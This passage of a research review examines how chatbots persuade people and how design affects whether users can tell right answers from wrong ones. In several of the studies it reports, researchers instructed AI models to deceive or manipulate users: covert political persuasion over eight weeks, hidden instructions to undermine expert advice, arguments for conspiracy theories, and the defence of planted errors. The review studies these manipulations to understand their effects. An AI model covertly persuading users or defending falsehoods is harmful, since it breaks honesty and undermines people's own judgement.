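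Chatbots also shifted voters on both sides of an election, but by less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, people who talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris became 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her. The increase did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters. With an average change this small, most people may not have changed their vote.

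### Does trust predict measured change?

The evidence on trust is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two earlier studies, including the one by Lin and colleagues, in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it. This agrees with Talk2AI and doesn't rely on people to report whether they changed their minds. But in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on whether teaching people about AI protects them from persuasion, trust in AI did not predict the outcome (*β* = 0.04, p = 0.62). Here *β* is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when trust is one standard deviation higher.

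A warning can make a chatbot much less persuasive while hardly changing people's general trust in AI. In experiments by Orchinik and Rand, 3,208 Americans discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to change their view. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present only one side. Without a warning, people moved 8.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced that change by about 48%, but it lowered general trust in AI by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

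So the warning probably didn't work mainly by lowering general trust in AI. Someone can keep a good opinion of AI overall and still become suspicious of a particular conversation. The model usually argued against the person's first answer, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time, so some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. This doesn't affect the comparison between people who saw the warning and people who didn't.

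*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a similar effect from a belief about one chatbot's motives. ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 among people who had first read a strong message that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The message weakened persuasion by a similar amount whether or not people trusted AI to give reliable information.

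Reading that ChatGPT was biased also made people rate it as less persuasive, by about 0.31 standard deviations. Their impressions moved in the same direction as their measured opinions, which suggests that self-reports like those in Talk2AI contain some real information. But people who had just read about the bias may also have been reluctant to admit that ChatGPT had persuaded them.

*Personalized to Persuade* comes closest to testing perceived competence. It separately measured people's trust in an assistant's competence and their emotional trust in it, along with how much their confidence shifted after they talked to it. People who placed more trust in its competence tended to shift more (*β* = 0.20), while those with more emotional trust tended to shift less (*β* = −0.20). Attributed intelligence and attributed experience showed a similar pattern in the countries task, and rating habits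 could again explain part of the result. Personality traits did not predict the shift, although more agreeable people reported more of both kinds of trust.

### Why need for cognition points both ways

People who enjoy effortful thinking reported more opinion change in Talk2AI, but in the experiments by Jones and colleagues they were less likely to adopt the answer a chatbot argued for. The studies used different measures, and the habit of agreeing may have affected the Talk2AI result, but the findings could both be correct. Jones and colleagues asked about logic and science, where someone who works through the problem can keep a right answer. In an open discussion of health misinformation, a person who enjoys thinking may take the chatbot's objections more seriously and notice more readily that their view has shifted.

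Jones and colleagues also gave participants in three of their experiments a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. People who scored higher were more likely to change their answer, but each additional standard deviation raised the chance by only about 4 percentage points. On the last question in the first two experiments, which was the one participants had felt least sure about, the chatbot persuaded people 84% of the time, so even those who scored well below average would usually have changed their answer. People who rated their own expertise in a subject highly were not significantly harder to persuade.

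People's stated opinions of the chatbot could also differ sharply from how they acted. In the first experiment, 61% of participants who had learned that the chatbot was wrong four times in a row still switched to its answer on the next question. This group later rated its reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

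## Does making a chatbot seem more human or more expert make it more persuasive?

People who trust chatbots more also tend to say a chatbot changed their minds, but this doesn't show that a more humanlike or expert-seeming chatbot would have persuaded them more. To find out, researchers change a chatbot's manner, or what people believe about the source of its arguments, and measure how much their opinions change.

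### How much chatbots persuade on average

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuasive AI moved people's views by about 14 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters and 4.7 for members of the public. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

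Persuasion may be much weaker in everyday use than in these experiments, where people had agreed to discuss whatever topic the researchers gave them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some people's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The covert arguments may have had so little effect partly because people seldom raised the subject.

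### A warm assistant and a tailored one

*Personalized to Persuade*, by the same researchers as the six-question experiment on checking, varied an assistant's warmth and whether it tailored its explanations to the user's background. The 407 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read about an invented city facing flooding. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. This would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

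They then questioned an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and had hidden instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers wrote its counterarguments in advance, so every version made the same ones. The warm version praised the user's questions and added emojis. The tailored version used analogies from the user's job, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, everyone decided on the budget and rated the experts again.

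| Version of the assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Share of approvers who switched to rejecting the budget | Trust in the assistant's honesty (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% | 5.09 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% | 4.80 |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% | 4.87 |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 points | 56% | 4.79 |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding warmth alone or tailoring alone reduced its effect on confidence by nearly 8 points, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as personality. The version with both was not significantly less persuasive than the plain one. Participants did notice the changes, rating the warm versions 5.41 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.49.

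The researchers suggest that personal references clash with a neutral tone but suit a warm one. They also suggest that praise may reveal an intent to persuade, and that analogies about someone's hobbies may dilute the arguments. They tested none of these explanations, and the pattern is unusual enough that it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Averaged across the tailored and untailored versions, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points, with a plausible range from a 6.5-point decrease to a 2.8-point increase. Any overall benefit from warmth was therefore probably small.

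Tailored answers were about 21 words longer than the others, and both tailoring and warmth made the text easier to read. When the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant, although the effect of each still depended significantly on whether the other was present. Neither length nor readability predicted how far confidence fell, so this doesn't show that either was the real cause. Tailoring made answers longer and easier to read so consistently that the analysis could hardly separate the three, and the uncertainty around the effect of tailoring nearly doubled.

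### Why so many people abandoned the experts' budget

Of the 291 people who approved the budget before the conversation, 166 (57%) rejected it afterwards. Of the 116 who rejected it at first, 11 (9.5%) later approved it. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on these decisions.

Average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60, so many people must have changed their decision without losing much confidence in them. Someone who is almost undecided can switch after a small change of opinion. A person can also think the experts are competent and still conclude their budget is too high.

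The gap between 57% and 9.5% exaggerates how much more people trusted the assistant than the experts. The assistant spoke last and argued only against the budget, so people who had already rejected it heard no new reason to approve it. Each of the assistant's answers also ended by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget, which may have hinted at the response the researchers expected. No group heard the same objections from a person, so we can't tell whether the source made any difference. The task also had no correct answer, so switching was not necessarily overreliance.

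### Chatbots that ask for donations

Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, varied a chatbot's personality through its choice of words. The eight versions covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Each of 360 people chatted for three minutes with one version, which asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity, and then said how much of an imaginary €10 they would give.

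Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions of the chatbot (p = 0.07). The pessimistic versions raised slightly more money, a borderline significant difference, even though people rated them as less trustworthy and 0.37 points less competent.

Yet people who thought the chatbot was more competent did give more, by €0.92 for each extra point of perceived competence. If perceived competence increased giving, the pessimistic chatbots should have collected about €0.34 less because they seemed less competent. Their gloomy stories may have outweighed this by making the animals' situation seem more urgent. Perceived competence may also have had little effect on giving. Participants rated the chatbot after choosing their donation, so those who gave generously may have rated it highly to justify the gift.

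The rational chatbots seemed 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones, which by the same reasoning should have brought in about €0.33 more. They did not collect significantly more, but with about 180 people on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small.

The test of authority was weaker still. The researchers asked 193 other people to identify the chatbot's personality, and only 59% correctly said whether it was authoritative or submissive. When a submissive chatbot was also optimistic, fewer than a quarter noticed that it was submissive. Authority made no significant difference to donations, but we can conclude little from this about whether a chatbot that really seemed authoritative would collect more.

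An earlier donation experiment led by Genç does not settle the question, because Genç and colleagues describe its result in two conflicting ways. They write in one passage that people were more inclined to give to an optimistic chatbot, and in another that the chatbot's attitude affected only trust.

### The same argument from an AI or an expert

Changing a chatbot's personality also changes what it writes. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only what they tell people about the source.

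In the experiment described earlier on conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs, Boissin and colleagues randomly assigned 955 people to be told they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o. The researchers also randomly varied whether it wrote in a neutral or humanlike style.

Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. A Bayes factor of about 518,000 favored a model without them, but this overstates the evidence that they have no effect. The alternative model included the label, the style and every combination of the two with the type of belief, and Bayes factors penalize unnecessary terms. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small effect of the label alone.

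*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) used written messages instead of conversations. In 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers labeled the argument as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it.

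The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made them 1.04 points less persuasive than the human expert label, with a plausible range from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Compared with no label, the AI label changed persuasion by only 0.11 points. This implies that the human expert label added a little over 1 point compared with no label, which is also too small to distinguish from chance.

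These results suggest that calling a source an expert adds little perceived authority when people can read the argument for themselves. The expert AI label had no detectable effect compared with unlabeled messages. Comparing the two labels with each other doesn't test expertise, because both included the word "expert". Authority may matter more for factual questions that people can't work out, such as which country has the larger population, because a bare answer, unlike a policy argument, gives them little to judge except its source.

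Small effects are still possible. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who didn't believe the label, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older people in particular found messages about 3 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

### A human label that did make a difference

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. In both groups, the same chatbot, with the same instructions, argued against the theory.

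Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. None of the invented humans was a medical expert, so medical authority can't explain their advantage. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their belief more. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, and may have judged their partner as more neutral because they had come to agree with it.

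The real difference may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people from the human group who doubted they were talking to a human, leaving about 182. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade, and the researchers could not remove the same kind of people from the AI group. If the 87 had changed their belief only as much as the AI group did, including them would have reduced the difference to about 4 points. If they had not changed their belief at all, the difference would have been less than 2 points.

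These exclusions can't fully explain why the two conspiracy experiments disagree, because Boissin and colleagues still found no difference after leaving out people who suspected an AI. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots and care more about the source when the subject is their health.

Other research on labels is also mixed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis that combined the results of 121 experiments, with 53,977 people in total. It found that AI and human sources were equally able to change attitudes and behavior, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. Stanford Graduate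 School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. These results may be compatible, because people can be willing to hear an argument without being persuaded by it.

### The number of factual claims

The amount of information in a conversation seems to matter more than most of these labels and styles. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by limiting an AI to the speed and message length of a human debater. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55 and took about 92 seconds to arrive instead of less than one. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

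The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive. People rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it almost 12 points lower each, out of 100. But they rated it 7.5 points more humanlike. The researchers had not told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so short, slow messages may have looked like someone typing. Seeming more human did not make up for the lost information, although it may have helped a little.

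Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. However, group averages hide most of the differences between individual people, and the groups differed in other ways too. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to notice false claims, since their sense that the other side had made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

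The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters were just as persuasive as the limited AI, although the published figures imply that they made only four or five claims per conversation. They may have chosen better arguments or answered objections more directly.

Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that content matters. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tested eight versions of a conversation between GPT-4 and 1,297 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Most versions reduced belief. The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, says these conversations work mainly because of the facts in the model's replies.

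In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models instructed to argue *for* a conspiracy theory could substantially increase belief in it, but were much less effective when told to use only accurate information. This restriction changed the arguments the models could make, while participants still knew they were talking to an AI.

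Facts may do less to change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues note that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act. But in their own donation experiment, an AI that explained what each gift would achieve raised donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers, so the facts may not be the only reason it raised more.

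### Did the experiments change impressions enough?

People's impressions of a chatbot may have little effect on how persuasive it is when they can judge its arguments for themselves. But many of these experiments may also have failed to change the impressions that affect persuasion, especially how competent the chatbot seems.

Most of the evidence suggests that seeming human does little to make a chatbot more persuasive. Most people believed the labels on the policy messages, but the labels hardly changed how persuasive the messages were. A humanlike style made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiment by Boissin and colleagues. The limited AI seemed more human but persuaded less. The COVID-19 experiment is the main exception, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

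We can't learn much from these experiments about how perceived competence affects persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the four versions. The researchers' measure of "trust in competence" also asked whether the assistant was honest, unbiased and had integrity, not whether it was knowledgeable. Gallegos and colleagues found that their labels did not change how accurate people thought the messages were, so their experiment can't show whether seeming more accurate would make a message more persuasive. The donation experiment changed perceived competence only slightly, and it changed the chatbot's words at the same time.

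Stronger attempts to change what people believe about a chatbot have had larger effects. In the experiment on economic misconceptions described earlier, DiGiuseppe and Robison told some people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. This warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without the warning, compared with 22% of those who read its strongest version. People who read that version also wrote more and argued back more, so believing that the chatbot was biased seems to have made them resist its arguments rather than ignore them. But the warning was about political bias, and people can think a chatbot is biased and still consider it very capable.

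Perceived competence is also hard to separate from content, because people judge competence partly by content. An AI that makes 37 claims may persuade because one of them is convincing, or because having so much to say makes it seem knowledgeable. Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, making more claims persuades people partly by making the AI seem competent, so the number of claims and perceived competence are not competing explanations.

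Good impressions can also result from the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues randomly assigned people to a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Those who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI afterwards. If researchers measured such trust only at the end, they could easily mistake it for a cause of persuasion.

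A better test would change perceived competence before the conversation and keep the arguments the same. Colombatto and Fleming did something similar with algorithms that made simple visual choices, by first showing people how often each one was right. Researchers could show one group a good record for the chatbot on similar questions and another group a bad one, check that the groups now judge its competence differently, and then give both the same arguments. The experiment might have to be very large. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 people to reliably detect a 3-point difference between labels, and detecting a 1-point difference would take about nine times as many.

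## Designing for trust that matches accuracy

Companies usually offer the same chatbot to people who trust it too much and people who barely trust it. A change that improves discrimination, meaning people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, can help both groups. A change that only makes everyone more doubtful also leads people to reject right answers. Few experiments on chatbot design report discrimination, but we can often calculate it from the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted.

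### Stating uncertainty

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an early test of uncertain wording, in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from an AI search tool that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of these groups, many of the answers expressed uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally. Participants could also search the web.

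| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without uncertain wording | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal uncertainty | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person uncertainty | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person uncertainty raised *d′* from about 0.76 to 1.24, because people accepted fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. The impersonal wording raised it to about 0.96, but its effect on overall accuracy was not significant.

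The tool's expressions of uncertainty poorly predicted its mistakes, so they probably helped mainly by prompting people to check. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people who saw the first-person wording said they did their own web search for about 34% of the uncertain answers and 23% of the others. If people had been unable to check, the same expressions might only have made them accept fewer answers.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on a chatbot's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". Such wording is useful only if it matches the answer's real chance of being right. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's own probabilities, people got better at telling right answers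 from wrong ones, even without looking anything up.

Showing the probabilities more directly has worked less well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two Law School Admission Test reasoning questions and to estimate how many beans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, the researchers highlighted the words in the advice that the model had given a low probability.

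On the reasoning questions, highlighting helped people reject bad advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice, so they did not clearly get better at telling good advice from bad. One difficulty with highlighting is that a model may give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well, even when it assigns the fact itself a high probability. Another version of the advice, which gave the reasoning but not the final answer, also made people rely more on themselves and took them significantly longer to use.

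### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Users can check an answer against a source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot, which was right half the time. The responses included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

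The first two columns of the table show what people accepted. The last two show their actual average score and a rough estimate of what they would have scored if the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and they had behaved the same way.

| What the response included | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | *d′* | Score with the chatbot 50% accurate | Score with the chatbot 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
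| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

A negative *d′* means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

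Explanations mainly made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources improved discrimination, as people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But, as with Users A and C earlier, better discrimination does not always mean a higher score. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, those who saw only explanations would outscore those who saw only sources once the chatbot was right more than about 75% of the time.

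Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if sources were available but they opened none. People chose whether to click, so opening a source may not account for the whole difference. The links in this study were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. In the six-question experiment described earlier, visiting more websites did not help, because many websites repeated the chatbot's mistake. If a chatbot takes an error from a web page and then cites that page, the source will make the error look better supported.

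Contradictions in an explanation can also alert people to a mistake. The explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil said the country has about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the particular questions may account for some of this gap.

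Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies for users. How useful this is depends on how much more often contradictions appear in wrong answers than in right ones. In one experiment, none of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of error. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, right and wrong answers contradicted themselves equally often, so contradictions didn't help identify errors.

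### What a general warning costs

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, people became more skeptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-written misinformation influenced them just as much.

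In the first of two event-planning studies by Colombatto and colleagues, the notice appeared on the same screen as the AI's plan, along with a suggestion to check important information. People who used the plans still missed steps that the researchers had removed. But everyone saw the notice, so people might have missed even more without it.

Bo and colleagues found a partial exception. One group saw each piece of advice with a reminder below it to verify the information. On the reasoning questions, this group followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. On the bean jars, the group didn't get better at choosing when to follow the advice, and moved less towards it overall. The improvement comes from only two reasoning questions, and the group's final scores on them did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no reminder.

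A warning that makes people reject answers indiscriminately does more harm as chatbots improve. User B in the earlier example, who rejected 30 of 100 answers at random, lost 9 points with the 80% chatbot and 13.5 with the 95% one. At 99% accuracy the loss would be 14.7 points, and on average fewer than one of the 30 rejected answers would be wrong. The warning may still be worthwhile if a single mistake could be disastrous, as with a drug dose.

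People may also stop noticing the warning. Bo and colleagues point out that users learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and a permanent warning on an accurate chatbot is a false alarm for most answers.

Specific warnings seem more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which learning where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. These warnings need regular updating, because a new model may fail in different places.

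### Plainer chatbots and commercial pressure

Making chatbots less warm or less humanlike might also help, but the evidence that it would make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones is weak. In the experiments described earlier, warmth seemed to raise agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Humanlike design did not significantly change trust overall, although reactions may have differed between countries. Describing chatbots as machines made people more alert to contradictions but did not change how often they agreed with the chatbot.

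Some humanlike features may help. *I'm Not Sure, But…* found that first-person uncertainty worked better than impersonal uncertainty and did not make the tool seem more human. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in which, according to the paper's title, a polite AI made people less susceptible to its false answers. A rule against friendliness or the word "I" could therefore remove a useful feature.

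Companies also have commercial reasons to keep chatbots humanlike. In the ten-country project, people sent more messages to the most humanlike version, and in the Conversea study they were more willing to use a personalized chatbot. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, by contrast, having the tool express uncertainty in the first person lowered people's willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, even though it made them more accurate.

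A company that relies on user ratings may also miss the problem. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation roughly doubled people's ratings of how well the chatbot had justified its answer. When the explanation came without sources, those ratings averaged 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. With an explanation, 28% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer, compared with 71% without one. Explanations would make the chatbot look better on both measures, even if people were not much better at telling when it was wrong.

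Blanchard and colleagues note that marketing can work against a company's own warnings, because advertising an assistant as reliable encourages people to treat its answers as already checked. Legal liability gives companies some reason to discourage that assumption. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

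### Adapting to the user's current trust

The measures described so far are the same for every user. Srinivasan and Thomason then tested an assistant that changed its behavior according to how much a person trusted it at that moment. As in the experiment described earlier, laypeople and doctors rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each problem. The simulated assistant was right 71% or 64% of the time, depending on the test, and the less accurate version also overstated its confidence.

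When trust was below 5, the assistant added a short explanation supporting its answer. For a diagnosis of acute laryngitis, it pointed to the patient's hoarse voice and recent cold. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons its answer might be wrong, such as pain around the right tonsil, which might suggest a different throat infection. The researchers compared this with an assistant that never gave such explanations and one that always did.

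They first tested the two kinds of explanation separately, looking only at problems where the person had initially disagreed with the assistant. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. The combined rate of overreliance and underreliance also fell in both cases, so people had become better at telling right advice from wrong rather than just more or less willing to accept it.

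Showing each kind of explanation only at the appropriate level of trust gave the best overall results. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. They also increased underreliance among laypeople with low trust when the assistant was well calibrated. The researchers suspect that people saw too many convincing explanations for wrong answers and stopped trusting them. When the assistant was overconfident, constant counter-explanations left highly trusting people worse off than no explanations.

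When people trusted the assistant a great deal, forcing them to pause for ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, even though the pause added no information. When trust was low, the researchers instead delayed the advice for ten seconds and showed a message that the AI was thinking. This did not help, and the message was false because the assistant was not doing any extra reasoning.

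The researchers then replaced the simulated assistant with a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and gave 30 people the adaptive version and 30 the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

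Across these moments of low and high trust, people using the ordinary assistant accepted correct advice about 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. For people using the adaptive one, the gap was about 31.8 points. The samples were small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Comparing only moments of low or high trust can also mislead, because the explanations could change people's trust. The "low trust" group may therefore have included different people or problems in each version, a difference that random assignment does not remove. But most of the comparisons also favored the adaptive assistant when the researchers included every disagreement, at any level of trust.

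The method takes time. People had to wait 15 seconds before they could respond to a supporting explanation, which is long when the median time per science question was about half a minute. They also had to rate their trust after every problem. This did not seem to change how they used the advice, but people might soon tire of it in everyday use.

A more accurate assistant would also need different rules. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much better than the user. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, 19 out of every 20 counter-explanations would cast doubt on a right answer. The assistant could instead give them only when the user's trust was high and its confidence was low.

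### Estimating trust without asking

The researchers tried five methods of estimating trust from the interaction so far. One used the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, and another used a statistical model trained on 1,350 earlier interactions. The best estimates correlated at about 0.51 with people's actual trust ratings. On a measure that combines the share of high-trust or low-trust moments a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct, none scored above 0.5 out of 1. The methods also required data on whether the AI's earlier answers were correct, which is usually unavailable to a chatbot in everyday use.

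### Questionnaires and behavior as warning signs

A simpler approach would be to give users a questionnaire and offer extra help to those most likely to overrely. Suppose general trust in AI correlates at 0.3 with overreliance, and both follow a bell curve. That correlation is fairly generous. In one of the reasoning experiments, trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in whether people consulted the chatbot repeatedly, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

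If a company flags the quarter of users who trust the chatbot most, about 38% of them will be among the quarter who overrely on it most, compared with 25% if it picked users at random. With a correlation of 0.3 between trust and overreliance, about 9.5% of all users are in the top quarter on both measures, which is 38% of the flagged group.

Out of 1,000 users, the company would flag 250. About 95 of them would be among the 250 most overreliant users, so the company would miss about 155 of that group. About 34 of the people flagged would be in the least overreliant quarter. Even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the share correctly flagged only from about 38% to about 48%.

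People's behavior may be more informative. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* analyzed the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, mostly students. They ranked survival equipment, summarized an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to include plausible errors. The researchers used a program to group similar stretches of activity, then looked for groups associated with keeping more or fewer of the chatbot's errors.

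They found five patterns. People who kept more errors tended to:

- paste text often, typically whole paragraphs five or six times a minute
- return to the chatbot for each small decision
- move quickly to prominent parts of the page and make few detailed edits
- pause, question the chatbot's answer and then accept it

The fifth pattern, reading the task carefully first, was more common among people who kept few of the chatbot's errors. Only nine people showed the pattern of hesitating before accepting an answer, but it suggests that asking a chatbot follow-up questions is a poor substitute for checking elsewhere. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, and one participant who disagreed with it said that discussing the reasons with it had convinced them.

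The interface could use these patterns to decide when to offer help. If someone pastes several paragraphs, for example, it could highlight the names and numbers and look for supporting sources. This would direct attention to specific claims, so it is more likely than a general warning to help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

But the behavior shows reliance more clearly than *over*reliance. Pasting a paragraph without editing it keeps any errors in it, so it is not surprising that frequent pasting went with more errors in this experiment. With a chatbot that is nearly always right, pasting without editing might be a sensible way to save time. People may also have pasted quickly because they had only 15 minutes for each task. The researchers say they had too little data to build a program that predicts overreliance, and they did not test the interventions they propose.

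Other evidence also suggests that past behavior is useful. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 315 conversations in which university students used ChatGPT during quizzes in the fall of 2023. Some of the students' behaviors strongly predicted whether they followed its advice, and students often kept using it in unsuccessful ways from one problem to the next. In the six-question experiment, most of the unexplained variation in whether people visited a website was also between people rather than between questions.

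A chatbot company could therefore probably identify users who habitually don't check its answers more accurately from their behavior than from a trust questionnaire, although no study described here compared the two methods directly. But a questionnaire makes it obvious what information the company is collecting, and it works from the first conversation, before there is any behavior to analyze.

Neither method shows which answers are wrong. After identifying a trusting user, the company still needs to give that person a reliable source, a good reason for doubt, or time to use their own knowledge. Otherwise it can only make the person accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

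### The ethics of profiling users

A system that detects overreliance may need to record every click, pause and pasted paragraph. These records could reveal what someone is working on, how well they understand it and how easily a chatbot convinces them. Users might accept this monitoring in a hospital's diagnostic tool but not in a chatbot they ask about their marriage.

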